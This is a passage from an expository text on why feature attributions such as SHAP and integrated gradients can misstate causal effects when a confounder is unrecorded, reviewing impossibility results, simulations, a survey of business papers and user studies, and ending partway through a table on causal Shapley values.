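DeGrave and colleagues preferred path methods partly because they guarantee that important pixels receive credit and unimportant ones do not. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, even without a confounder. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how the prediction would respond to a modest change in one feature.

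Two models that use only marker $A$ show the difficulty. The first is $f=A$. The second rises by three days per unit of $A$ until $A=1$, then falls by one day per unit, so $f=4-A$ for $A \ge 1$. Both predict 0 at $A=0$ and 2 at $A=2$, so with a baseline of zero, completeness requires an attribution of +2 to $A$ in both models for a patient with $A=2$. But slightly lowering this patient's marker lowers the first model's prediction and raises the second's.

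Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen under two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models must be rich enough to include simple bent lines like the second model, as neural networks usually are. Then, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. It follows that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

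$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

where the two terms are its worst-case rates of correct positive and correct negative answers. Guessing at random achieves a sum of exactly 1.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and that credit each feature with its own function when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet both conditions. Conditional Shapley values do not when features are correlated, because they can credit a marker that the model never uses. Linear models are an exception to the theorem. Most methods describe them correctly, so the attributions for $f=A+B$ are still reliable as a description of that model.

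A worst-case result does not show how often attributions fail in practice. For one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient at the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method worked well on images. For integrated gradients, a baseline of average values generally did worse than one of minimum values, and the researchers saw no way to know in advance which baseline to use.

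They propose instead to query the model directly, changing the feature many times and watching the prediction. They calculate that, for ten watermark pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of cases in which the pixels matter, without false alarms. The letter swap was a small experiment of this kind. *RoentMod* extends the idea by adding synthetic disease to real X-rays and measuring how the predictions change. Such queries test only the model, so the hospital could not use them to learn whether lowering $A$ would shorten the stay.

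## Simulations in which the true effects are known

The hospital example is simple enough to solve by hand. Researchers have also tested attributions on simulated data, using ordinary software, limited samples and models too complicated to solve by hand. They write the equations that generate the data, withhold a column, train a model on the rest and compare its attributions with the effects they built in.

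### The subscription company

The most detailed of these simulations is the one behind the subscription company whose customers renew more often if they report more bugs. Dillon and colleagues generated 10,000 customers and withheld two variables from the model: how much each customer needs the product, and how many bugs the customer runs into. Write $N$ for product need, which has a standard deviation of about 1, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Need affects two of the recorded features directly:

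$$\text{discount}=\tfrac14\bigl[1-\sigma(N)+u\bigr],\qquad \text{bugs reported}=\text{bugs faced}\times\sigma(N),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the number of reports is rounded. The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Customers who need the product report more of the bugs they meet, about 73% at $N=1$ but only 27% at $N=-1$. Need also raises monthly usage, and heavier users meet more bugs.

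Each customer then renews or leaves at random, with log odds of renewal equal to

$$1.26N+0.56\,\text{usage}+0.70\,\text{economy}+0.35\,\text{discount}-0.0175\,\text{bugs faced}+0\times\text{ad spend}+\cdots$$

The remaining terms cover sales calls, other interactions with the customer, the time since the last product upgrade, a constant and noise. Bugs reported do not appear in the equation, so reporting a bug has no effect on renewal.

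Dillon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on the eight recorded features and computed its SHAP values. To find a feature's true effect, they set it to the same value for every customer, ran the equations again and recorded the average renewal rate. This is the intervention $do(x)$, which a simulation can carry out exactly.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect according to SHAP | Source of the error |
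|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Unrecorded product need |
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Unrecorded product need |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Overlap with recorded features |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Overlap with interactions |
| Economy | Positive | About right | – |

Discount, ad spend and bugs reported had the largest attributions overall. A manager who used this ranking to decide where to act would start with three features that have little or no effect on renewal.

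The error for bugs reported arises because need for the product affects renewal far more than bugs do. One extra bug lowers the log odds of renewal by 0.0175, while one extra unit of need raises them by 1.26, so it would take 72 bugs to cancel one unit of need. A customer who reports many bugs has probably met more of them, but probably also needs the product more.

The attributions for discounts have the wrong sign for the same reason. Among the simulated customers, a discount ten percentage points larger is associated with a product need about 0.65 units lower. The lower need reduces the log odds of renewal by about 0.8, while the larger discount itself raises them by only 0.035. (This calculation treats the relation between need and discount as linear and ignores the other features, which carry some information about need.) The model correctly predicts that customers with large discounts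 are more likely to leave. But if the company cut discounts because of these attributions, it would lose a few customers who would otherwise have stayed.

The attribution for the economy is unbiased because the simulation draws the economy independently of everything else, including product need, the missing cause.

SHAP can draw a chart that groups features carrying the same information about the outcome, but this checks only half of the condition, because the chart can't show how a feature relates to a variable that nobody recorded. The economy stands apart from the other features in the chart. Discounts and bugs reported also look fairly independent of the other recorded features, yet product need distorts their attributions the most. Dillon and colleagues say that checking for unrecorded confounders requires knowledge of the business, which business partners supply in their story.

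### Ad spend and double machine learning

Ad spend also has no effect on renewal, but it receives credit for a different reason. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily and on those who have had a recent upgrade. Both usage and the time since the last upgrade are in the table, and once they are known, ad spend adds no information about renewal. A perfectly fitted model would not use it. XGBoost did because it favors simple models, and using one feature that summarizes two others makes the model simpler.

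The credit for ad spend is therefore a fitting error, which should shrink with more data and a more flexible model. The error for discounts would remain, because it is part of $E[Y\mid X=x]$ itself.

Double machine learning is a method for estimating the effect of one feature when the analyst has measured its confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest from the possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the feature.
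2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction from the outcome.
3. Regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the feature.

If ad spend does affect renewal, customers who receive more advertising than their usage and other features would suggest should also renew more often than those features would suggest. Writing $T$ for the feature, $W$ for the confounders and tildes for the leftovers, the estimated effect is

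$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum\tilde T\,\tilde Y}{\sum\tilde T^2},\qquad \tilde T=T-\hat E[T\mid W],\quad \tilde Y=Y-\hat E[Y\mid W].$$

The predictions in the first two steps can come from any kind of model, so the analyst doesn't need to assume that the confounders act linearly. The last step gives an average slope, not a separate effect for each customer.

The method found no evidence that ad spend has an effect (p = 0.85). If ad spend had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. A high p-value can't prove that an effect is exactly zero, but here the simulation's equations show that it is.

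Dillon and colleagues then applied the same method to discounts, controlling for the other seven recorded features, and estimated a large negative effect. The other features predict product need only roughly, so subtracting the predictable part of the discount did not remove the influence of need. Customers with unexpectedly large discounts still tended to need the product less.

This failure can be calculated exactly in the hospital example. After controlling for $B$, the residual of marker $A$ is $A-B/2$ and the residual of the stay is $3U-1.5B$. Regressing the second residual on the first gives a slope of 1. Double machine learning would therefore estimate that each unit of $A$ adds a day in hospital, the same biased weight that ordinary training produced.

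Controlling for more features can also hide a real effect, as it does with sales calls. In the simulation, each call raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27. Only 0.035 of this is direct. About 0.105 comes from the extra interaction that a call creates, and 0.126 from the increase in the customer's need for the product. If a model also receives interactions, SHAP attributes part of the calls' effect to them. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values were closer to the true effect. Double machine learning also misses part of a feature's effect if the analyst controls for something that the feature causes.

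Analysts who don't know the causal graph cannot tell whether to control for a related feature or drop it. Dillon and colleagues think controlling is generally safer, because unnecessary controls tend to hide or split real effects, while missing controls tend to create false ones. Collider bias is an exception. In the hospital's drug example, controlling for marker $A$ made a harmless drug look harmful.

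### Ability, education and wages

The scikit-learn tutorial on wages omits a single common cause from a linear model, so its result is easy to check against the omitted-variable formula. scikit-learn's equation for a person's hourly wage is

$$\text{wage}=2\,\text{college}+5\,\text{ability}+0.2\,\text{experience}+1\,\text{parent's wage}+\text{noise}.$$

Ability and a parent's wage both make a college degree more likely. The tutorial's equations imply these coefficients when the sample is large:

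| Feature | True effect | Ability included | Ability omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 2 | 2 | About 3 |
| Ability | 5 | 5 | – |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Parent's wage | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |

Among people whose parents earn the same, graduates score about 0.19 higher on ability than non-graduates. Multiplied by 5, this difference adds almost 1 to the apparent effect of a degree. About 38% of the simulated people have a degree, so the marginal Shapley value of a graduate's degree would be about 1.8 per hour, of which about 1.2 is causal.

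The parent's wage is independent of ability in the whole population, but its coefficient falls slightly because of collider bias. A graduate with poorly paid parents is likely to be more able than one with well-paid parents.

Omitting ability increased the apparent effect of a degree by half but barely reduced the model's accuracy. In this simulation, the parent's wage accounts for more than four fifths of the variation in wages, while ability directly contributes only about 1%. A missing cause can therefore account for little of the total variation and still be large compared with the effect of one feature.

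Sun, Xia and Liu, in *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, a 2024 conference paper, use the same story for a non-linear model. Ability is a random number between 0 and 1, education is ability plus another such number, and weekly income is education times work time, plus ability. Work time also lies between 0 and 1. On average, a person's ability is half of their education score, so a well-trained model learns

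$$f=\text{education}\times\text{work time}+\tfrac12\,\text{education}.$$

For someone with an education score of 1.5 and the maximum work time of 1, the Shapley values are as follows.

| Function explained | Education | Work time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal part of income | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Trained model | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

Education gets two thirds more credit than it should, and work time gets the right amount. Marginal and conditional values agree because education and work time are independent. Integrated gradients from an average baseline gives the same four attributions, so the choice between the two methods makes no difference here. (Sun and colleagues print 0.625 and 0.875 for education. Their calculation uses 0.5 for the average of education times work time when work time is 1, and that average should be 1. The error of 0.25 is the same either way.)

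### Mercury and fish

An omitted confounder can also reverse a sign in a neural network, as Guimbaud, Plantevit and colleagues (2025), in *SEANN*, demonstrated with a simulation modelled on environmental health research. Eating a reasonable amount of fish lowers some health risks, but fish is also an important source of mercury, which raises them. The researchers drew 1,000 cases in which mercury and fish intake had a correlation of 0.8, and generated the outcome from

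$$Y=1+\text{mercury}-2\,\text{fish}+5\,\text{stress}+10\cos(\text{body mass index}),$$

with all features on a standardized scale. They then removed fish intake from the data and trained a small neural network on the rest. According to its Shapley values, mercury protected people.

The omitted-variable formula predicts this, since it gives mercury a weight of 1 (its own effect) plus $-2\times0.8$, which is −0.6. Guimbaud and colleagues found an average absolute difference of 1.32 between the network's Shapley values for mercury and those of the true equation. A weight that is wrong by 1.6 would produce an average difference of about 1.28, so the missing confounder, rather than the network's imperfect training, accounts for nearly all of the error.

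Their remedy, SEANN, adds a penalty during training whenever the network's response to a feature departs from an effect size established by earlier studies. In this experiment, the researchers gave the network two copies of the mercury column. The penalty kept the network's response to one copy close to the established effect, while the other copy could pick up the influence of fish. The error for the constrained copy fell to 0.013.

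This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers supplied the exact coefficient and the network reproduced it. In practice, the effect size would come from a meta-analysis, which pools estimates from many studies, and those studies might have missed the same confounder.

In one experiment, Michiels and colleagues removed a variable from the causal graph that their version of integrated gradients needs, but kept it in the data. The typical error in a feature's indirect effect rose from about 29% of that effect's size to between 74% and 79%. This increase measures the harm done by a wrong graph, not what the model learns in training, and it adds to any bias in the model.

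### Removing variables one set at a time

An analyst rarely knows whether a table contains too few variables or too many. Removing variables in stages shows how much the choice matters, and Vowels (2022) did this in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* for a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. As a check, Vowels first gave all three models eight independent features with equal effects, and every method produced about equal importance scores for them.

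The main test used 10,000 cases from a more tangled system. The letters are Vowels's own, so $A$ here is not the hospital's marker:

$$X=C-2A,\quad K=A,\quad D=-2X,\quad Y=2K-D,\quad G=D,\quad H=0.5\,Y,$$

with random noise added to each variable. (An eighth feature, $F$, responds to $X$ and affects nothing else.) Raising $X$ by one unit lowers $D$ by two and so raises the outcome $Y$ by two. $G$ is a by-product of $D$, and $H$ is a by-product of the outcome itself. $A$ is a common cause of $X$ and $K$, and so a confounder of $X$ and the outcome. The weights in the table are those that the equations imply for a linear regression in the original units.

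| Features removed | Regression weights | Prominent in the neural network's Shapley values | Prominent in the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $K$: 1, $D$: −0.5, $H$: 1 | $K$, $D$, $H$ | $H$ alone |
| $H$ | $K$: 2, $D$: −1 | $K$, $D$ | $C$, $D$ |
| $H$, $D$ | $K$: 2, $X$: 1, $G$: −0.5 | $X$, $G$ | $G$ |
| $H$, $D$, $G$ | $K$: 2, $X$: 2 | $X$, $K$ | No clear pattern |

The regression and the neural network largely agreed, and both were consistent with the causal graph. $X$ had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome but received no credit while $D$ was in the model, because it affects the outcome only through $D$. The weight of $X$ equaled its full effect only after Vowels removed $H$, $D$ and $G$. When $H$, a consequence of the outcome, was left in the table, it received half of the credit that belonged to $K$ and $D$.

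The random forest differed from the other two, both in its Shapley values and in its built-in importance scores, which measure how much each feature improves the trees' splits. Vowels found its results hard to predict even knowing the graph. Part of the explanation is that, once $D$ is known, $C$ determines $K$ to within about 0.2, compared with an overall standard deviation of 0.8, so a forest can use $C$ in place of $K$ and predict the outcome almost as well. The forest may also favor $C$ because $C$ alone correlates more strongly with the outcome than $K$ alone does. Vowels used default settings for the forest, and other settings might have divided the importance between $C$ and $K$ differently.

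Vowels concluded that explanation methods can't reliably identify variables that matter, because they may assign little or no importance to one that is strongly associated with the outcome. This criticism is fair if the reader wants to know about associations, but a weight of zero for $X$ correctly describes the effect of changing $X$ while $D$ stays fixed.

Vowels recommends mutual information for finding associations. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, without assuming a linear relation, but it doesn't show whether the association is positive or negative. A simple correlation does, but its sign would be misleading for $K$. $K$ raises the outcome by two per unit, yet their correlation is −0.59, because $A$ raises $K$ while lowering the outcome through $X$. Vowels also recommends causal discovery, which uses patterns of independence in the data to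 reconstruct the graph. A standard algorithm got this graph nearly right, with one arrow starting from the wrong variable and some directions undecided, but its data included every common cause.

None of Vowels's runs left out the confounder, but the same equations show what would happen if one did. If $A$ and $K$ were missing along with $H$, $D$ and $G$, the weight of $X$ would fall from 2 to about 1, and $C$ would get a weight of about 1 although it affects the outcome only through $X$. An analyst using these weights would underestimate the effect of $X$ by half and expect $C$ to affect the outcome even with $X$ held constant.

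### How large the bias is in real data

Researchers determine the size of the bias in a simulation when they choose how strongly the missing cause affects the outcome and how closely it relates to the features. Mercury looked protective because its simulated correlation with fish intake was 0.8. Any correlation below 0.5 would have left its weight positive, and at 0.3 the weight would have been 0.4, too small but with the right sign. Researchers who want to illustrate a problem also have a reason to choose numbers that make it visible.

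Simulated and real data on schooling can be roughly compared. Leaving ability out of scikit-learn's simulation raised the apparent effect of a degree by half. In Griliches's data, with work experience held constant, leaving out IQ raised the apparent return to schooling by only about a tenth. The simulation may exaggerate the bias, or the difference may arise because IQ is a poor measure of the ability that matters for earnings.

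Researchers can get closer to real conditions by removing a recorded variable from a real dataset. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Under Latent Confounding*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Pollek (2023) trained networks with and without one variable on bicycle rental data, graduate admissions data and an artificial dataset. Removing the variable could change the SHAP values considerably, most of all for features with high correlations. For the real datasets, however, Pollek could compare the results only with the network trained on all the recorded variables, which may themselves omit a common cause. Variables that people chose to record may also differ in importance from those they did not.

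## Evidence that users are misled

A distorted attribution does little harm until someone treats it as a fact about the world. Published papers show how often researchers write about attributions as if they were such facts, while experiments can show what people believe or decide after seeing an explanation. These two kinds of evidence should be kept separate, because a careless sentence in a paper does not prove that its author or readers hold a false belief.

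### How business researchers describe their results

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed business papers that used SHAP or LIME (LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the predictions for similar inputs). The 2026 version of their review covers 181 papers, 94% of which used SHAP. In 42.5% of the papers, the authors treated explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome. The rate was 16.1% in the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% in the other 125.

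One of the review's sample sentences begins, "Positive SHAP values indicate that the variable has a facilitative effect". Of the papers Wang and colleagues name, one used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used SHAP to find what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and based advice to managers on the results. A third recommended machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary least squares regression).

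Besides causal claims, Wang and colleagues counted statements that a feature is *associated* with the real outcome, rather than with the prediction. Some of those statements are probably true, since an accurate model picks up associations. But a paper met the criteria for misuse only if its authors had also derived managerial or policy recommendations from the explanations. Anyone who recommends acting on a feature assumes that the action would change the outcome, even if they describe only an association.

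The 42.5% is a rough figure. Human coders and an AI model, GPT-5.2, both classified the papers, and the researchers re-read those on which the two disagreed. One criterion is unclear because it required a severity rating of 4, while the scale in the model's instructions stops at 3. The sample was also not random, because for the general part of the review, the researchers screened search results until they had 150 suitable papers, then added a fuller search of the leading journals.

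### How often such conclusions would be right

Wang and colleagues also tested whether such conclusions would be correct. They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from equations they wrote, trained the best model they could find on each, and compared its explanations with the equations. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and varied in how many squared terms and interactions affected the outcome. The models received every feature that mattered, so none of the errors in the explanations came from an unobserved confounder.

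They used two scores. The direction score for a feature $j$ is the share of tests in which its attribution and the true outcome move the same way when the feature alone is shifted by an amount $\delta$:

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl[\phi_j(x+\delta e_j)-\phi_j(x)\bigr]=\operatorname{sign}\bigl[g(x+\delta e_j)-g(x)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the true equation. If the true change is negligible, the attribution passes only if it hardly moves either. The strength score compares two rankings of the features by average absolute attribution, one computed from the trained model and one from the true equation. It is a rank correlation, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

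On average, SHAP did well on both the strength and direction scores, and better than LIME. But both methods did badly on a minority of datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, which means it ranked the features badly, and LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A researcher with real data has no true equation to compare with, so they can't easily tell whether their dataset is one of these.

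Correlation between features was the main cause of poor scores, although the simulations contained little of it. In each dataset, Wang and colleagues built just one feature partly from another, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1. At a correlation of 1, the two features are identical. Suppose their true coefficients are 0.8 and −0.5, with no squared or interaction terms. The data then determine only the sum, 0.3, and a model that splits it evenly gives each feature a weight of 0.15, so the feature that lowers the outcome appears to raise it. Business data often contain many correlated features, so scores on real data could well be worse.

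In the paper's own demonstration, the SHAP ranking also doesn't match the coefficients. The demonstration simulates whether people download an app, using ten features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared directly. Privacy concern has by far the largest coefficient, −2.0, but peer influence, with a coefficient of 0.8, has the largest average SHAP value in the trained model. One possible reason is that privacy concern is correlated with technical savviness, which has the opposite effect on downloads.

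More accurate models had better scores. An increase of five percentage points in test accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But accuracy did not guarantee consistent feature rankings. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. In one dataset with 20 features, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

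They suggest treating this disagreement as a warning sign. When equally accurate models ranked the features similarly, SHAP's ranking was usually closer to the truth. Agreement between models had a correlation of 0.79 with the strength score, but only 0.33 with the direction score. Averaging the explanations of several models is not a reliable remedy, because the main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction score, while the appendix reports that it lowered the score.

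This check would fail with an unobserved confounder, because equally accurate models can have the same biased weights, as they do in the original hospital. In the version where $A$ is a protective substance, both markers would have a direction score of zero, because each marker's attribution rises with its value, but raising $A$ shortens the true stay and raising $B$ has no effect on it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Their example is a study of restaurant survival in which the researchers used SHAP to pick out potentially important features, then estimated their effects with a causal inference method.

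### A causal claim in a gait clinic

Medical researchers sometimes openly claim that Shapley values measure causal effects, and defend that claim. In *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, a study of the records of 9,504 gait-clinic patients, Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022) describe Shapley values as an established and principled method for "quantifying causal effects".

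They supported this with a causal graph as well as an attribution. The graph had ten groups of variables and 23 main causal paths, and they used software to work out from it which variables to hold fixed for each question. They then trained a flexible model on those variables and computed its Shapley values. If the graph is correct and the selected variables are well measured, this procedure removes the confounding before the attribution begins, so whether the values are causal depends on the graph.

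Its weakest point is how it handles the patient's underlying condition. The graph includes the condition as an unrecorded variable, and the models substitute the diagnosis, sorted into five categories. But 70% of the patients fall into one category, cerebral palsy, which ranges from mild to severe, so holding the diagnosis fixed doesn't separate mild cases from severe ones. The other measurements in the models, such as strength and spasticity, partly reflect severity, but that also makes them proxies for it, like the blood markers in the hospital example.

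Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling the diagnosis variable crude and naming severity as the most obvious addition. They left out the standard severity scale for cerebral palsy partly because clinicians assign it by watching what a patient can do, so it may be a consequence of the impairments rather than their cause. They think a proper graph would show unrecorded severity affecting both the patient's physical impairments and gait. Severity is then an unobserved confounder when the outcome is a feature of gait.

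Schwartz and colleagues could test only a small part of the graph. It implies 496 statements that two variables should be unrelated once certain others are held fixed. They checked the 50 simplest, because the rest involved too many variables for reliable calculation. Many of the 50 hold by definition, since walking speed is the product of step length and step rate. The researchers did not calculate how strong a missing cause would have to be to overturn their results.

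They had much better evidence for one finding. In the models, each degree of twist in the shin bone turns the foot by about 0.6 degrees, and each degree in the thigh bone by about 0.3. Surgeons at the clinic had corrected these twists in some patients, and measurements before and after surgery showed effects of about 0.7 and 0.3 degrees. The surgery was not randomised, but it changed the bone directly, so it is a far more relevant check than accuracy on held-out patients.

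No such check supports the finding that strength and motor control are the main causes of mobility. In the model, a difference of two standard deviations in strength corresponds to 20 points on the mobility scale. A severe condition could weaken a child's muscles and also limit mobility in other ways, for example by affecting cognition, which the graph omits. The attribution for strength would then include part of the effect of severity. It may also not measure the total effect of strength if strength works partly through other impairments in the model. Part of that effect would then be attributed to those impairments, as part of the effect of sales calls was attributed to customer interactions in the subscription simulation.

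The paper uses causal language but also includes caveats. Schwartz and colleagues warn that Shapley values "do not necessarily predict changes associated with treatment", because a patient may compensate for what the surgeon corrects. For example, a child whose thigh bone has been straightened may turn the pelvis inwards and lose half the benefit. When the model's results suggested that some patients save energy by walking with bent knees, the researchers proposed a mechanism and said that it needed testing by experiment or simulation. But a clinician who looks only at the charts would see bars labelled as causes, without these warnings.

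### Counterfactual explanations and the willingness to act

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 364 participants across two online experiments what they believed after seeing counterfactual explanations. The study used these explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction, rather than feature attributions.

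Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. In the first experiment, 93 people were randomly divided into three groups. The first group considered nine factors without hearing about any AI system. The second group learned that an AI system used the factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also received an explanation for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

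For each of the nine factors, all participants then answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect people with the factor to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor in the hope of raising his salary. The first question concerns association, and the third concerns the effect of acquiring the factor. The factors included plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, and likely consequences of one, such as a penthouse apartment.

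The explanations made people more willing to recommend action than the prediction alone or no AI system did (p < .001 for both). Compared with the prediction alone, they did not significantly change how strongly people expected the factors to be associated with a high salary (p = .36). So the explanations seem to have affected beliefs about causes but not about associations. This mistake matters for a confounded model because its associations can be real even when the causal effects are not.

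The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report $\eta^2=.03$, which means that a participant's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers. The effect also depended on what people already believed. The explanations made no significant difference for education and employment sector, which participants in every group already thought worth changing. The increase came from the other seven factors, including office plants and expensive haircuts.

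In the second experiment, with 271 new participants, the explanations again raised participants' willingness to act. This time the prediction alone also raised it above the level of the group that wasn't told about an AI system. Telling people that a system uses a factor may be enough to make them more willing to act, even without explaining how the system uses it.

Half of the participants in the second experiment also read a warning. Those who received explanations were told, at the start and again before the questions, that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors need not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations describe correlations too. The warning lowered their willingness to act (p = .01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction, but it was still higher than among people who had not heard about any AI system.

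These results may not carry over directly to attributions. A statement about what would have happened if Tom had owned a plant sounds like advice to buy one, but a bar chart of SHAP values does not. The task may have added to the effect, since participants were trying to help a friend and could reasonably assume that the explanations were meant to be useful. The warning came close to telling participants how to answer. Participants had no money or health at stake. Tešić and Hahn invented the factors for the experiment, so there was no trained model and no confounder.

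### Reading more into a chart than it contains

Charts can mislead people too, even when every number in them is correct. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 participants in the United Kingdom four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. One was a bar chart in the style of a SHAP summary, but its bars showed other measures of feature importance: the absolute size of the weights in a logistic regression or, for a decision tree, how much each feature improved the splits.

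For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The other sounded relevant, but the correct answer was "impossible to infer". For the bar chart, one such statement was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars show only how important each feature is to the model, not whether it raises or lowers the risk.

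Participants understood the bar chart and a map of the model's decisions better than the other two explanations, a counterfactual and a description of the model itself. But they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the bar chart and the map. People who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation did not settle the question. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be easier to over-interpret because it is easy to follow.

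A SHAP plot that shows the sign of each value would prevent the mistake about direction, but users could still fill in other things the chart leaves out. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which users drew conclusions about the whole model from attributions for single predictions. All of these mistakes are about the model. Xuan and colleagues did not ask whether participants also thought that losing weight would reduce a person's *actual* risk, which would have required a further inference beyond the chart.

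### Employment counsellors who saw SHAP values

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied real decisions and real SHAP values. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union used a model that predicted whether newly registered people would be unemployed for a year or more. The researchers randomly chose three job centres where 79 counsellors would see SHAP explanations. The 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, and the researchers later checked who had remained unemployed.

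When the model rated someone as high-risk, the explanation listed the six features that had raised the predicted risk most, sometimes including college education. The model tended to associate a degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower the ratings of people with degrees. Wan and colleagues inferred this disagreement from the ratings and did not ask the counsellors what they believed.

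Showing a degree among the reasons for a high-risk rating made the final decisions less accurate. Across 5,728 high-risk ratings, when a degree was not on the list of reasons, accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points lower at the centres with SHAP than at the others. When a degree was on the list, the gap was 10.4 points wider.

Most of the additional loss came from cases in which counsellors changed the rating. The researchers used a regression to estimate how changing a rating related to being right where a degree was on the list, or would have been at the centres without explanations.

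| Centres | Accuracy of changed ratings compared with kept ratings |
|---|---|
| Without SHAP | 16 points lower |
| With SHAP | 28 points lower |

Counsellors chose which ratings to change, so the table does not show what would have happened if they had changed others. With only six centres, differences between them could also explain part of the overall result.

This experiment shows a different mistake from the one Tešić and Hahn found. The counsellors were forecasting, so it did not matter whether a degree causes unemployment. Wan and colleagues do not explain why the model linked degrees with a higher risk, but graduates who turn to a public employment service may differ from other graduates in ways the service does not record. If so, a counsellor might reject the attribution because it makes no sense as a causal claim, and lose useful information about who is likely to stay unemployed.

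Wan and colleagues think SHAP drew counsellors' attention to the disagreement and away from other features. The changes in confidence fit this explanation. When a degree was on the list, counsellors who kept the model's rating became more confident, while those who changed it became less confident. But the experiment measured accuracy and confidence, not beliefs about causes, so any account of the counsellors' reasoning is an interpretation.

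### The step that these experiments leave out

The three user studies differ in what participants saw and in what the researchers measured.

| Study | Explanation | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tešić and Hahn | Counterfactuals | 364 members of the public | Willingness to recommend acting on a factor |
| Xuan and colleagues | Overall feature importance and three other kinds | 200 members of the public | Conclusions about the model |
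| Wan and colleagues | SHAP values | 156 employment counsellors | Accuracy of forecasts, and confidence |

Only Wan and colleagues used Shapley attributions, and none of the three studies used integrated gradients or withheld a confounder from a model and then measured what people did with its attributions. The claim that confounded attributions lead to bad decisions is therefore inferred from two separate sets of evidence. Derivations and simulations show that the attributions can misrepresent the effects of acting, and the review of business papers and the salary experiments show that people often treat explanations as guides to action.

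Part of this inference follows without an experiment, because a doctor who relied only on the attributions would have to make the same decision about marker $A$ in both matched hospitals and would be wrong in one.

An experiment could show how far people rely on explanations alone, rather than also using what they already know. Doctors know that many blood markers reflect an illness without causing it, and participants in the salary experiments generally gave low ratings to buying an office plant even after receiving explanations. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much influence when people know less about the topic, but they did not test this.

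The subscription simulation would suit such a test. Researchers could show managers the SHAP values of the model trained without product need, ask them to set the discounts, and run the equations to see how many customers renewed. Comparing these managers with others who saw only the predictions would show whether the attributions had made their decisions worse. A third group could receive the warning along with the SHAP values.

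## Attribution methods that use a causal graph

Acting on an attribution requires knowing how the features affect one another and the outcome, which the trained model and its data do not fully determine. Several research groups have therefore let the analyst supply this knowledge as a causal graph. Most of their methods still explain the model's prediction, so their attributions still include the effect of an unobserved confounder. Do-Shapley values instead explain the outcome under intervention and can remove that effect, but the available data are often insufficient to compute them.

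### Causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, fill in the unknown features as they would be if someone had set the known ones in the real world:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

If a known feature affects an unknown one, the unknown feature's distribution shifts accordingly, but it stays the same if the two are correlated only through a common cause.

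In the obesity and sleep apnea example, the model uses only apnea. Obesity still gets credit under conditional values, whatever the reason the two are correlated, but causal values depend on that reason. Let $x$ be the person's obesity relative to the average, $\alpha$ the average rise in apnea per unit of obesity, and $\beta$ the model's weight on apnea.

| Why obesity and apnea are correlated | Marginal credit to obesity | Conditional | Causal |
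|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden genetic cause of both | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x$ | 0 |
| Apnea causes obesity | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x$ | 0 |
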